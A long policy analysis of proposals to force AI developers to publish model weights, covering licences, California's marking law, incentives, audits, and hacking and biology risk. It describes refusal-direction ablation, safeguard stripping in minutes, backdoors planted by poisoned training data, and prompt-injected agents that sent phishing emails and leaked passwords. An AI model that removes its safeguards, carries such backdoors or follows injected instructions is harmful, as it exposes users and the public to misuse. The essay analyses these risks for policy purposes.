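The largest survey of compliance, "From Hugging Face to GitHub" by James Jewitt and colleagues, covers the licences people declare in public. It traced licences from about 364,000 datasets and 1.6 million models on Hugging Face into 140,000 software projects on GitHub, the main site where programmers share code. In 35.5 per cent of the steps from a model to an application, restrictive terms disappeared because the application carried a permissive licence. This is a high rate of carelessness, but it doesn't show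 that a third of those developers did anything the model's owner had forbidden. A programmer may put the permissive MIT licence on a project and mean it to cover only their own code. The next user, however, sees "MIT" and has no reason to look for a ban on commercial use earlier in the chain. This is discouraging for a prescribed licence's requirements to keep records and pass on its terms, since both depend on everyone in the chain taking some trouble.

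### California tries revocation

California has already passed a much narrower law in this area. The *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) requires developers of generative AI to put a hidden mark in the images, video and audio their systems make, but not in text. The mark lets software identify the content as AI-generated. The original act applied to systems with more than a million monthly users and took effect on 2 August 2026, after a postponement.

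The legislature foresaw that a licensee might remove the marking, so it made developers require licensees by contract to keep the system capable of marking its output. A developer that learned a licensee had disabled this capability had 96 hours to revoke the licence, and the licensee then had to stop using the system. A developer that broke the act risked a civil penalty of 5,000 dollars per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation. If a licensee kept using the system after revocation, public lawyers could seek a court order against it and their legal costs.

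A company that rents out a closed model can easily revoke access by switching off the user's account, but revoking a licence for published weights means telling the user to stop using a file they already have.

The amending bill, SB 1000, would at first have made the duty stricter. The June 2026 draft, analysed in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026), cut the time limit to 72 hours and dropped the million-user threshold, so the duty to revoke would also apply to small developers. The draft softened the duty by limiting it to an "identifiable" licensee and not requiring developers to monitor anybody. The bill had passed the Senate by 33 votes to 1, and the committee recorded no opposition.

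Within weeks, GitHub (owned by Microsoft), Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs jointly asked for changes. They argued that open-source licences are perpetual and irrevocable by design, and that people build on shared code because nobody can take the permission back. They also thought revocation unnecessary, since the act already applied directly to anyone who modified and deployed a system. They proposed that developers only notify users of good practice in their documentation, as a European code of practice allows. All four publish or host open models or code, so they had a commercial interest in keeping developers' duties light.

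Kühn (2026), in *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*, called this sophistry. He writes for the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that defends free software and often criticises GitHub. He says the coalition named no AI system whose distribution the law would actually block, and he thinks the widely used systems are not free software anyway. He also argues that the MIT licence lets a distributor add further terms, so a company could release a model under MIT plus a clause that satisfies California. The GPL, a licence that requires people who share modified versions to do so on the same terms, already ends automatically for anyone who breaks it. It also bars anyone who cannot meet both the GPL and some other legal obligation from passing the program on at all.

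Kühn is right that open licences and termination can coexist, and the coalition's statement glossed over this. But his solutions don't quite cover the case the bill addressed. A developer can add a clause to its next release, but that release is then no longer under plain MIT, and people who downloaded the previous release under plain MIT keep their permission. The GPL provision he relies on stops people from passing copies on, whereas the bill required them to stop using the system. Someone who alters a GPL model and runs it privately hasn't broken the GPL.

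WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation that works on video evidence, argued for keeping termination. The act's duties on large online platforms do not begin until 2027, and they concern platforms that knowingly strip marks from content. They do not cover a licensee who alters the system so that it never adds the mark. If such licensees face no consequence, WITNESS argued, some AI content will be clearly marked while similar-looking content is not, and the public will learn that marks are unreliable. This is a serious objection to doing nothing about licensees, but it is less convincing as a defence of revocation, which only works on licensees whom the developer can identify and whose permission it can withdraw.

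The coalition got most of what it wanted when the governor signed SB 1000 on 30 September 2026. The law took effect the same day and removed the user threshold, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts AI Spokespeople, Chatbots and Content Disclosures Laws* (2026). Under the new procedure, described in Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), a developer who knows that an identifiable licensee has broken the marking still has 72 hours to act, but may now either terminate the licence or send a notice. The licensee then has 96 hours to repair the system or stop using it and making it available, including copies and modified versions, and must report back. If the developer receives no satisfactory report, it must inform the state's Attorney General. Developers still have no duty to monitor licensees.

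Suppose a developer publishes an image model under Apache 2.0, and a stranger downloads it, deletes the few lines of code that add the mark, and posts the altered model elsewhere. The developer doesn't know who the stranger is and has no duty to find out, so nothing happens. Even if the stranger's name comes out, the developer can't withdraw the permission, because the licence makes it irrevocable. *Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) describes this as the point of open-source permission, which persists for everyone who has downloaded a copy. And if copyright doesn't cover weights, the stranger never needed permission. The developer can send a notice, and the statute then puts pressure on the stranger directly. This improves on the 2024 version, but it works on one named person at a time, and people who got the altered copy from the stranger may have no dealings with the developer.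 People outside California may reasonably ignore the procedure.

A release mandate with a restrictive licence would have one advantage, since the restrictions would be in the licence from the first download and no earlier permissive grant would interfere with them. Enforcement would still depend on knowing who holds a copy. California has a second approach that depends less on this. From January 2027, under a 2025 amendment, a site that offers models for download may not knowingly make available a generative system that fails to add the marks. There are few large sites of this kind, and they have legal departments and can take files down. If Hugging Face removed a model, people would keep the copies they already had, but new copies would be harder to find.

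## How might compulsory release make AI safer?

People who want companies to publish weights give four reasons why release could make AI safer. It might remove the profit that pays for the race to build stronger models. It would let outsiders examine those models, and it would give people who defend computer systems some tools that closed providers refuse them. It could also stop a few companies from controlling the technology alone. The first reason depends heavily on the licence attached to the weights, and the others depend on it less.

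### Taking the profit out of the race

Gold promises a law that "would actually slow things down". It would most likely do so by making new models harder to fund. A company trains an expensive model, sells access while nobody else has anything as good, and uses the income, or the prospect of it, to pay for the next model. If every cloud company can sell the same model from the day it comes out, competition pushes the price towards the cost of computing, and the company that trained the model may never recover what it spent.

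An invented example shows how much depends on the licence. Suppose a model costs $3 billion to train. If its developer keeps it closed, it earns $0.8 billion a month in gross profit (revenue minus the cost of running it) for six months, until a free model of equal quality ends that profit. Six months is a realistic lead, given the lags that Epoch AI and AISI measured.

| Invented case | Gross profit over six months | Result after training costs |
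|---|---|---|
| No release | $4.8 billion | gain of $1.8 billion |
| Same-day release, permissive licence, profit falls to a tenth | $0.48 billion | loss of $2.52 billion |
| Same-day release, non-commercial licence that everyone obeys | $4.8 billion | gain of $1.8 billion |
| Same-day release, non-commercial licence, 30% of the profit leaks away | $3.36 billion | gain of $0.36 billion |

Under the permissive licence, nobody who expected these figures would train the model. Under the non-commercial licence, the company has the same reason to train it as before, and it still makes money as long as it loses less than 37.5 per cent of the profit to licence-breaking. Those losses might stay fairly low, because commercial hosts are the easiest licence-breakers to find. The licence term that protects the developer's income therefore removes most of the slowing effect, so a legislature can't do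 much to slow development while also sparing developers.

The example covers only one model, but investors may accept a loss on this year's model because they expect a large profit later. A permanent mandate with a permissive licence would cut the expected profit on all later models too, so it could discourage investors more than the table suggests. There is already some sign of this in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026), which notes that some open-weight laboratories report trouble raising capital because their business looks less attractive when the weights are free. Hedlin wants the American government to promise tens of billions of dollars to laboratories that deliver open models meeting set standards of performance and safety. Combined with a mandate, that money would restore much of the incentive that Gold wants to remove.

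The policy writer Dean Ball has argued that open weights threaten investment in frontier models. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), published on the competition policy blog Truth on the Market, replies that customers who value frontier models will keep paying for them, so free substitutes do little harm. This is a reasonable answer while the free models are months behind. Under Gold's law, the free model would be the frontier model itself, and the threat to investment that Ball fears would be roughly what Gold hopes for.

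Even with a permissive licence, a company could avoid the loss by keeping the model for internal use, which Gold's law exempts. It could use its best model to write its own software and help train a successor, and sell only the results. Companies already have such models. In its account of the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI (2026) described one of the attacking models as an internal research prototype, more capable than its GPT-5.6 Sol and never meant for release.

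Companies also sell some models only to selected customers. According to *小扎炮轰AI末日论！超级智能要人人可用，少数人控制才危险* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind went only to institutions that had passed a check. If such sales don't count as offering a model to the public, a mandate would make them more attractive. Suppose the invented company could make only half its original profit, or $2.4 billion, from private contracts and internal use. It would lose $0.6 billion, against $2.52 billion if it published, so it would clearly do better to withhold a model it had already trained. Gold's claim to Amodei that the law has "nothing in it to game or dodge" therefore seems too confident, and the strongest models could end up further out of public view than they are now.

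Another gap is that an American statute could bind a foreign company only if it sells to Americans. Hedlin lists GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8, all Chinese, among the most capable open-weight models. Their makers already publish their weights, so a mandate would be little burden to them, and it would give them the weights of the best American models on launch day. It is hard to say what they would do with those weights. If Chinese laboratories mostly follow the American ones, as the White House's accusations of distillation imply, then slowing the American laboratories would eventually slow the Chinese ones too. If the Chinese laboratories could have advanced on their own, the American weights would give them a better starting point, and the law would mainly slow Americans.

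Some American companies would also lose little. A business can profit from giving one product away if that raises demand for another that it sells, which economists call commoditising a complement. Nvidia's chip business benefits in this way. Meta relies on advertising for its income, and Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that the company said in August it was opening the weights of a new model, Muse Glimmer, and would do the same for a version of its larger Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks. A permissive mandate would hurt Anthropic and OpenAI far more than Meta. Some companies might drop out of the race, but those left would be the ones with the most money from other businesses, and they would face less competition.

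So the slowing argument is plausible for companies that depend on selling access to their models, provided the licence is permissive and they can't easily withhold the model. It is weak for the rest of the industry.

### What forced sharing did to invention

Governments have made companies share their technology before, and economists have measured the effects. The best studies concern patents, which give an inventor the right to stop others using an invention for a number of years. Under compulsory licensing, the government lets others use a patented invention without the owner's consent, with or without a royalty.

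After the United States entered the First World War, it confiscated German-owned patents, and from 1919 it licensed them to American firms. Moser and Voena (2012), in *Compulsory Licensing*, divided organic chemistry into 7,248 narrow fields and compared the 336 in which American firms had taken at least one licence with the rest. Patenting by American inventors rose by about 20 per cent more in the licensed fields. American firms chose which patents to license, so they might have picked fields that were already about to grow. To test this, Moser and Voena checked French inventors, who could not use the licences, and found no such rise. The full effect took eight or nine years to appear.

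The Bell case is closer to a dispute about large technology companies. In 1949 the American government sued the Bell System, which ran most of the country's telephones, and accused it of shutting competitors out of the market for telephone equipment. A 1956 settlement required Bell to license all its existing patents free of charge, 7,820 of them, or 1.3 per cent of all American patents then in force. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, counted how often other companies' later patents cited Bell's, and compared the count with citations of similar patents held by others. Follow-on invention rose by 17 per cent over the first five years. Young companies, small ones and individual inventors accounted for more than two-thirds of the increase.

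Forced sharing did not clearly discourage the owners. Baten, Bianchi and Moser found in *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention* that the American seizure was associated with 28 per cent more invention in Germany. Bell built less on its own patents after the settlement, but the fall was smaller than the rise among other companies. Watzinger and colleagues think this was probably because Bell was a monopoly and regulators set its permitted rate of return.

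In both episodes, forced sharing led to more invention. That is encouraging for anyone who wants release to spread invention, but awkward for Gold, who wants a law that slows AI down.

A patent, unlike a developer's unreleased weights, is already public, so a compulsory licence for it gives competitors permission rather than information. The patent may also leave out what they most need. Moser and Voena mention that the German firm BASF kept critical details of the Haber-Bosch process, which makes ammonia for fertiliser and explosives, out of its patent application. American firms needed nearly a decade to reproduce the process. Published weights work as soon as someone loads them onto a large enough machine, so the benefits and the developer's losses should both come much faster. But weights don't explain how to train the next model, so follow-on work might go mostly into new uses of existing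 models.

The studies are also weak evidence about a law that covers every future model. Bell had to license its existing patents royalty-free, but could charge reasonable royalties for later ones. Watzinger and colleagues point out that Bell was not active in the new industries that grew out of its patents, so they saw no reason to expect the settlement to discourage it from innovating. The argument that compulsory release would slow AI development depends on that kind of discouragement. A mandate limited to retired models would resemble the Bell settlement much more closely than one requiring release at launch.

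Watzinger and colleagues found no increase in follow-on invention in the telephone equipment market, which the lawsuit was supposed to open. Bell's local telephone companies kept buying from Bell's own factory and refused to connect anybody else's telephones, so a rival that could use Bell's patents for free still had nobody to sell to. The version of the paper published in 2020 also concludes that innovation rose lastingly but only outside telecommunications. An AI company with free access to model weights could face a similar problem if its larger rivals own the data centres, office software or phones through which customers reach a model.

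### Letting outsiders look inside

In the industry letter they signed in July, Microsoft and others argue that closed models can fail "in ways that outsiders cannot detect", whereas a broad community can examine an open model and find its weaknesses. They assert this more than they demonstrate it, but some research supports them.

Some safety tests only require running a model without its maker's involvement. The Manhattan Institute memo cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that DeepSeek-R1 became up to 50 per cent more likely to write code with severe security flaws when the request mentioned subjects such as Tibet or the Uyghurs. In June 2026 the consultancy Booz Allen reported that three of the four Chinese coding models it tested wrote more vulnerable code when told that the user worked for the American government. Testers can run the same tests on a closed model through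 its paid service, but the developer can see the requests and may change the model before anyone repeats the test.

Other research has to read or alter the numbers inside the model. In "Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" (2024), Andy Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models and found in each a single pattern of internal activity that accompanied refusals. Erasing the pattern largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The researchers could not have run this experiment through an ordinary paid service. The 2025 study that moved a fix for a backdoor from a small model to larger ones needed the same kind of access. Arditi's result also shows the drawback of openness, since it helps to explain how refusals work but gives anyone who holds the weights an easy way to remove them.

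The letter compares open weights with open-source software, where many readers find and repair mistakes. The comparison is somewhat generous, because nobody can read a trillion weights the way a programmer reads source code to find a faulty line. The Manhattan Institute memo cites research by Anthropic and AISI in which as few as 250 poisoned training documents were enough to plant a backdoor. Outsiders with the weights can look for a backdoor, but according to the memo, verifying that an open-weight model contains no hidden instructions is challenging, if not impossible.

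Developers could also let outsiders examine a model without publishing it. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in "Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" (2024) that auditors who can only send questions and read answers will miss problems. They want auditors to have access to the weights, and describe technical, physical and legal safeguards to keep the weights from leaking, such as doing the work on the developer's premises. An auditor could then run Arditi's experiment on a closed model without the public receiving a copy.

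Controlled access has one large advantage over a mandate like Gold's, because it can cover models that are not for sale. After the July attack, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study dangerous behaviour in AI systems, to assess how its models had behaved. They included the internal prototype, whose weights Gold's law would not have required OpenAI to release. The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed could examine a model before release, when the developer can still fix it.

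A company that chooses its own auditors can undermine their independence by picking friendly ones and limiting what they examine and publish. METR and Redwood Research committed to disclosing the terms of their engagement and the scope of their work, which helps, but other scientists still can't repeat an experiment on a model they can't get. A law could remove much of the problem by providing for the auditors' appointment and guaranteeing their right to publish. If inspection were the only aim, a legislature could also require release under a non-commercial licence, since researchers rarely need to sell the model. Neither option requires the permissive release on which the argument that compulsory release would slow AI development depends.

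### Tools for defenders

The best-documented case of closed models failing a defender occurred at Hugging Face in July 2026. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company had a log of more than 17,000 actions by an intruder and wanted to use AI to work out what had happened. It first sent the log to leading closed models, which *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

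Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines. The security team used it to reconstruct the order of events, identify which credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys in hours instead of the usual days. Because the model ran in-house, the analysis didn't send any of the stolen credentials in the logs outside the company.

Advocates of looser rules used the story at once. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that such models "let us do that work without asking anyone's permission". David Sacks concluded that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones perform easily. Hugging Face was more careful in its own disclosure, where it explicitly declined to treat the episode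 as an argument against safety measures on hosted models. It advised defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own machines before an attack.

That advice doesn't require a mandate. GLM-5.2's maker had already published it voluntarily, and it was good enough for the job even though it trailed the best closed models by months. The episode is good evidence that defenders need some capable open model, but much weaker evidence that they need the best one on launch day. The case for compulsion would be stronger if Chinese developers stopped publishing their models, for instance because Beijing imposed the export restrictions it was apparently considering.

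Closed providers can also make exceptions. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which lets approved defenders use its models for security work. A company that joins before an attack is less likely to be locked out during one. But somebody has to approve each defender. The programmer antirez, who created the widely used database Redis, warns that volunteers who maintain open-source software will find fewer bugs if they are outside such a programme. He adds that attackers with money will get hold of frontier models or train open ones for the purpose. Trusted access also doesn't solve the privacy problem, because the defender still has to send stolen credentials to another company.

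Same-day release would help these volunteers, but it would help attackers just as soon. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Open Questions On Open Weights* treats the current lag between closed and open models as a modest protection. If closed models turned out to be safe and open ones dangerous, people would have about six months' warning to prepare. Requiring release on launch day would remove that warning.

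### Spreading the power

On 28 July 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an article in the Wall Street Journal called "The AI Future Is for Everyone". He argues that the important question about superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities, is who will have access to it. Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026) quotes his case for individual empowerment over control by a few institutions. Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Concentrating AI Power in a Few Companies Is ‘Dangerous’* quotes his reply to people who think AI is so dangerous that only a few should control it: such "an extreme concentration of power seems dangerous" itself.

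He argues that people want different things from life, so a single superintelligence, or a small group of experts in charge of one, would have to override somebody. Infobae's *La concentración de la superinteligencia podría deformar la economía y la política* (2026) reports that he also sees no support in history for the hope that an absolute power will look after everyone kindly. He would rather rely on people checking one another. In his example, a person who alone had a superintelligent lawyer could win in court even when in the wrong, but if everybody had one, the courts would be fairer and faster than they are today.

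The argument about concentrated power is serious, and it doesn't depend on trusting Meta. But the lawyer example only requires that everyone can use a superintelligent lawyer, and people can use a model without holding its weights. In a longer August essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg promised free versions for billions of people and an auction for those who want to pay for more computing power. If Meta ran that service, it could still change or withdraw the lawyer, and a litigant who bid more might well get a better one.

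Published weights would address the first of these problems better than Zuckerberg's own plan does, because no company can withdraw a copy that somebody else holds. They would do less about the second, because whoever owns the most computing power can run more copies of the same model for longer, and a mandate that covers only weights does not change who owns the data centres. A licence that banned commercial hosting would also leave most people dependent on the developer.

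Zuckerberg doesn't ask for compulsory release, or even for the voluntary release of everything. 凤凰网 reports that he promised in 2025 to be careful about which capabilities Meta made open, and that he thinks biological risks need more coordination between governments and institutions. This exception is sensible, and it limits the argument. Two equally good lawyers can check each other because each can answer the other's case before a judge. If thousands of people hold a model that can help design a pathogen, the careful ones have no comparable way to stop someone who uses it for that purpose.

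## What harm could compulsory release do?

A release mandate would do the most harm if a model could help someone carry out a serious attack and the developer's control over its use was the main safeguard against such help. The danger a mandate would add depends on what the best closed models can do and how soon someone would have published an equally capable model anyway.

### Protections that do not survive publication

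A model whose weights are published keeps its trained refusals but loses a closed provider's other protections. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* points out, for example, that the classifiers Anthropic uses to block answers about biological weapons could not protect an open model that users ran on their own hardware.

People can quickly remove a released model's safeguards. In May 2026 the Financial Times and Alice, an AI safety group, tested models whose safeguards had been removed. According to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), which republished the report, the newspaper used a free tool to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware. The altered Llama answered questions that the original had refused, and an altered version of Google's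 Gemma 3 helped with violent and criminal requests. The tool's creator said that people had used it to make more than 3,500 such models, which had been downloaded 13 million times. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, counted about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that had been retrained specifically to lack safeguards.

The newspaper's test is good evidence that refusals are easy to remove. It is weaker evidence of danger, because the report doesn't compare the answers with what a determined person could find in a library, and neither model was near the frontier in 2026. Altering a model with trillions of weights would also take far better hardware, but only one person has to do it, because everybody else can download the altered copy.

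Google replied that all open models face this problem and that it tests its own rigorously before launch. A person close to Meta said the company withholds models it judges to pose a catastrophic risk unless it finds a sufficient remedy. Under Gold's launch-day rule, Meta could withhold such a model's weights only if it didn't offer the model to the public.

Some open models will comply with malicious requests with hardly any alteration. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of malicious requests, against 8 per cent for American models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. It also planted malicious instructions in the material that AI agents were working on. Agents built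 on the same DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely to follow them as agents built on American frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and passed on users' passwords. One of the four American models was gpt-oss, whose weights OpenAI had published, so the difference is probably due more to how the developers trained their models than to openness.

The 8 per cent figure would be little reassurance under a mandate, because it measures how well models resist trick prompts, and someone who holds the weights can remove the refusals instead. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) treats such results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse an open model. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers added well-known tricks. It never refused in ten longer exercises that asked it to write working exploits (code that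 takes advantage of a software flaw) without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did. A mandate would make companies release the better-safeguarded American models too, and people outside those companies could then remove the safeguards.

### Anthropic's case and Masnick's objections

In his July post, Dario Amodei calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He worries about more capable ones, which he thinks may be riskier than closed models because their developers lose control of them. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that supporters of open weights see this loss of control as the main attraction, since no single company can then decide who uses a model or how.

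Anthropic's post also disputes the industry letter's claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely. He gives the example of biology, where a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defending a population would take years even if everything went well. He doesn't claim to have proved this, and wants the compulsory tests he has proposed to settle the question. He says the testing would have to include China to be effective.

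Mike Masnick, who edits the technology blog Techdirt, doubts Amodei's warning. In *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) compares it to an old complaint about open-source software, that publishing code helps attackers find its flaws. He writes that in practice, publishing code has usually helped people find and fix those flaws faster. He thinks Amodei gives little evidence that AI is different, and that Anthropic markets its products by describing them as dangerous. He also asks why Amodei wants a crackdown on distillation as well as safety tests. Masnick argues that a test would catch a dangerous capability however the model acquired it, so the crackdown only hurts cheaper competitors.

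The point about distillation is partly misdirected, because Amodei proposes the crackdown mainly to stop the Chinese government from catching up with the United States, a separate worry from misuse. The crackdown would certainly also help Anthropic's sales. The comparison with software works fairly well for hacking. If an open model finds a flaw in a web browser, the browser's maker can repair it and send out an update within days. The comparison works badly for biology, because human immune systems can't be updated in this way.

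Masnick is right that Anthropic has a stake in the answer. The company has published no open-weight models, and Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) describes it as alone in defending a business model that OpenAI and Google also depend on. This stake is a good reason to prefer tests by people outside the company, which Amodei also asks for.

### Hacking

The most useful measurements come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test. It compared Kimi K3, the strongest open model the institutes had tested, with the strongest closed models four days before Kimi K3's weights were published. In one part, models received 41 known flaws in a component of the Chrome browser and tried to build attacks from them. Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the worst outcome for a victim, which lets the attacker run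 any program on the target machine. The most capable models achieved it on 20 of the 41 tasks on average. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, Kimi K3 step 17 and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, and the two most reliable closed models finished it in six and seven.

For these tests, the institutes switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, the filters that run around a model, so the models were in roughly the same condition as a published copy would be. The results are therefore a reasonable estimate of the capability Gold's law would have given the public that month, which is much greater than Kimi K3's. The tests didn't measure how well the models would do against a well-run company, because the simulated network had no defenders, the models faced no consequences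 for attacks that would have set off an alarm, and the designers had deliberately left a way through.

People who think a mandate would add little danger reply that open models will reach the same capabilities within months anyway. This view gained some support in August, when the Chinese developer Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the model scored 84.5 per cent on a test of finding known security flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Among the models Z.ai tested, it came behind only those two on building exploits.

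Z.ai reported these scores itself, and developers' own figures can overstate how well their models perform. DeepSeek's published results for V4 Pro suggested that it matched American models about two months old. When CAISI (2026) tested it on benchmarks chosen in advance, some of them private, it performed like a model about eight months old.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, linked to the GLM-5.3 announcement when he warned that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He also has a commercial reason to dislike free competitors. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* answers that early tests of other open models suggest the alarm may exceed the threat, and cites Kimi K3's failure on all 41 tasks. That failure isn't very reassuring, because Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities. On hacking, the reply that similar models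 would be public within months anyway has some force, but it depends on other developers continuing to catch up and publish. It also treats a few months as unimportant, and defenders with software to repair would disagree.

### Biology

Anthropic and OpenAI have both treated their leading models as possibly dangerous in biology since 2025. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that May, it added stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make weapons capable of mass casualties. OpenAI took a similar precaution with GPT-5 in August. Neither company claimed to have proved that its model was dangerous, and each was assessing its own product. A company may want a model to look safe enough to sell, or dangerous enough to justify keeping the weights private, so its assessment could be wrong in either direction. Both companies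 also relied on classifiers running on their own servers, and a mandate would release stronger successors to these models without that protection.

The one randomised trial in a real laboratory, reported in "Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology" (2026), found only a modest effect. In the trial, 153 novices attempted tasks resembling the steps needed to produce a virus. Some could use AI models and the internet, and the others only the internet. About 5.2 per cent of the AI group completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

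That range includes both a slight hindrance and more than a doubling. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent virologists. It provides little evidence about what a trained biologist could do with those models, or about the models that a mandate would cover in late 2026.

OpenAI tried to measure the worst case before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. In "Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs", Eric Wallace and colleagues retrained the model to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and hacking, as an attacker might. The retrained model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" danger level in both fields. It was at most slightly better at biology than the open models already available.

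This is the right kind of test for an irreversible release, even though OpenAI ran it on its own model. But the reassuring result depended on gpt-oss being weaker than a model OpenAI already sold. Gold's law would often make a company publish the strongest model it sold, so there might be no safer closed model to compare it with.

### Leaving the dangerous material out

If a model never learned dangerous material, an attacker can't get it just by removing the model's refusals. In "Deep Ignorance" (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights after filtering text about biological threats out of the training data. Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the subject, with no observed loss in unrelated abilities. To simulate an attack, the researchers then retrained the models on 300 million tokens of the relevant material over 10,000 steps,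 each a small adjustment of the weights. The filtered models resisted this far better than models whose protections were added after training.

Casper later estimated that curating the data gave a roughly tenfold improvement. He also said current techniques withstand only a few dozen steps of hostile retraining, or a couple of hundred at best. He seems to have meant protections added to a finished model, but he clearly doesn't regard the problem as solved.

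Filtering has other limits. The filtered models could still use dangerous information if somebody put it in the prompt, so an attacker with the right documents would get some help. A much larger model might also infer some of the missing information from ordinary biology. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the Financial Times that a filtered model may be too naive to notice when someone is using it for harm. Filtering seems less promising against hacking, because finding a flaw in a program takes much of the same knowledge as writing a good one.

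Even so, OpenAI used filtering for gpt-oss, and Amodei mentions promising work by Anthropic and AE Studio on training models in separable modules. Hedlin wants the United States to develop these methods and share them with China, much as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union.

Even a mandate that doesn't mention filtering could encourage it. A company that had to publish any model it sold to the public might sell a version with little knowledge of pathogens and keep the full model for customers it had vetted. This would make the public somewhat safer, but a biologist at a small university might find it harder to get a useful model.

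### Positions between a ban and a mandate

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, is neutral. He doubts that open weights can last, but thinks a campaign to ban them now would use up political goodwill and fail. He expects smaller disasters to come first and governments to react to them. Hackers might do billions of dollars of damage, for example, and the authorities would step in long before the internet collapsed. He is more worried about bioterrorism, but notes that the median death toll in Wikipedia's list of attacks by non-state groups is zero, and expects AI to make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective.

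Astral Codex Ten itself raises the best objection to this, that bioterrorism is so rare and AI improves so fast that nobody may attempt an attack between those two points. The ban Alexander expects in reaction would also stop new releases without removing existing copies. His argument suits today's voluntary releases better than a mandate, because it relies on danger growing in visible stages, and launch-day release would give the public each new jump in capability at once.

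Zvi Mowshowitz thinks open frontier models are unsafe and that nothing can fix this. He expects open models to match Claude Mythos within about a year, by which time people will either have repaired enough software or have to live with the damage. He accepts that someone might knowingly choose an unsafe release for its benefits. For safety research, he prefers controlled access like the access Casper and colleagues want for auditors. His claim that nothing can make open models safe may be too strong for biology, where filtering has had some success, but on hacking his argument is the stronger one so far.

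*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* also weighs the two sides. It estimates that publishing models able to give amateurs significant help would kill around 100,000 people a year in expectation, though this is a personal judgement not based on direct measurement. The essay still considers open weights useful against AI takeover, which it sees as a larger danger, because they speed up safety research and make the public more aware of what AI can do. Someone who accepts the estimated death toll could therefore still hesitate to ban release.

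Others would make release depend on the result of an evaluation, as in the tiers that *Beyond the Binary* proposes. That paper, however, found no commonly adopted standard for when or how developers should publish advanced models. A rule that combines an evaluation with a mandate is sensible but awkward to draft. If a company could keep selling a model that failed the evaluation as a closed service, failing would protect its income, so it would have a reason to help its model fail. If it could not sell the model at all, the evaluation would amount to a government permit.

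### What a delay would buy

Axios reported that Z.ai was holding back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, while selected security partners used the model in controlled environments.

A six-month delay written into law could do the same on a larger scale. Defenders could use the closed model to find and repair flaws in widely used software before attackers had a copy of the model. AISI already describes the natural lag between closed and open models as this kind of preparation time. The benefit would last wherever people installed the updates. A hospital that never updates its old equipment would gain much less, and so would a volunteer maintainer who couldn't get access to the closed model during the six months.

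If Amodei is right that defences against biological threats take years, delaying release by six or twelve months would give little protection. The extra time might make better tests possible, and perhaps a decision not to publish a model, if the law permitted that decision. Under a fixed timetable, a model that could help design a pathogen would still be released on schedule.

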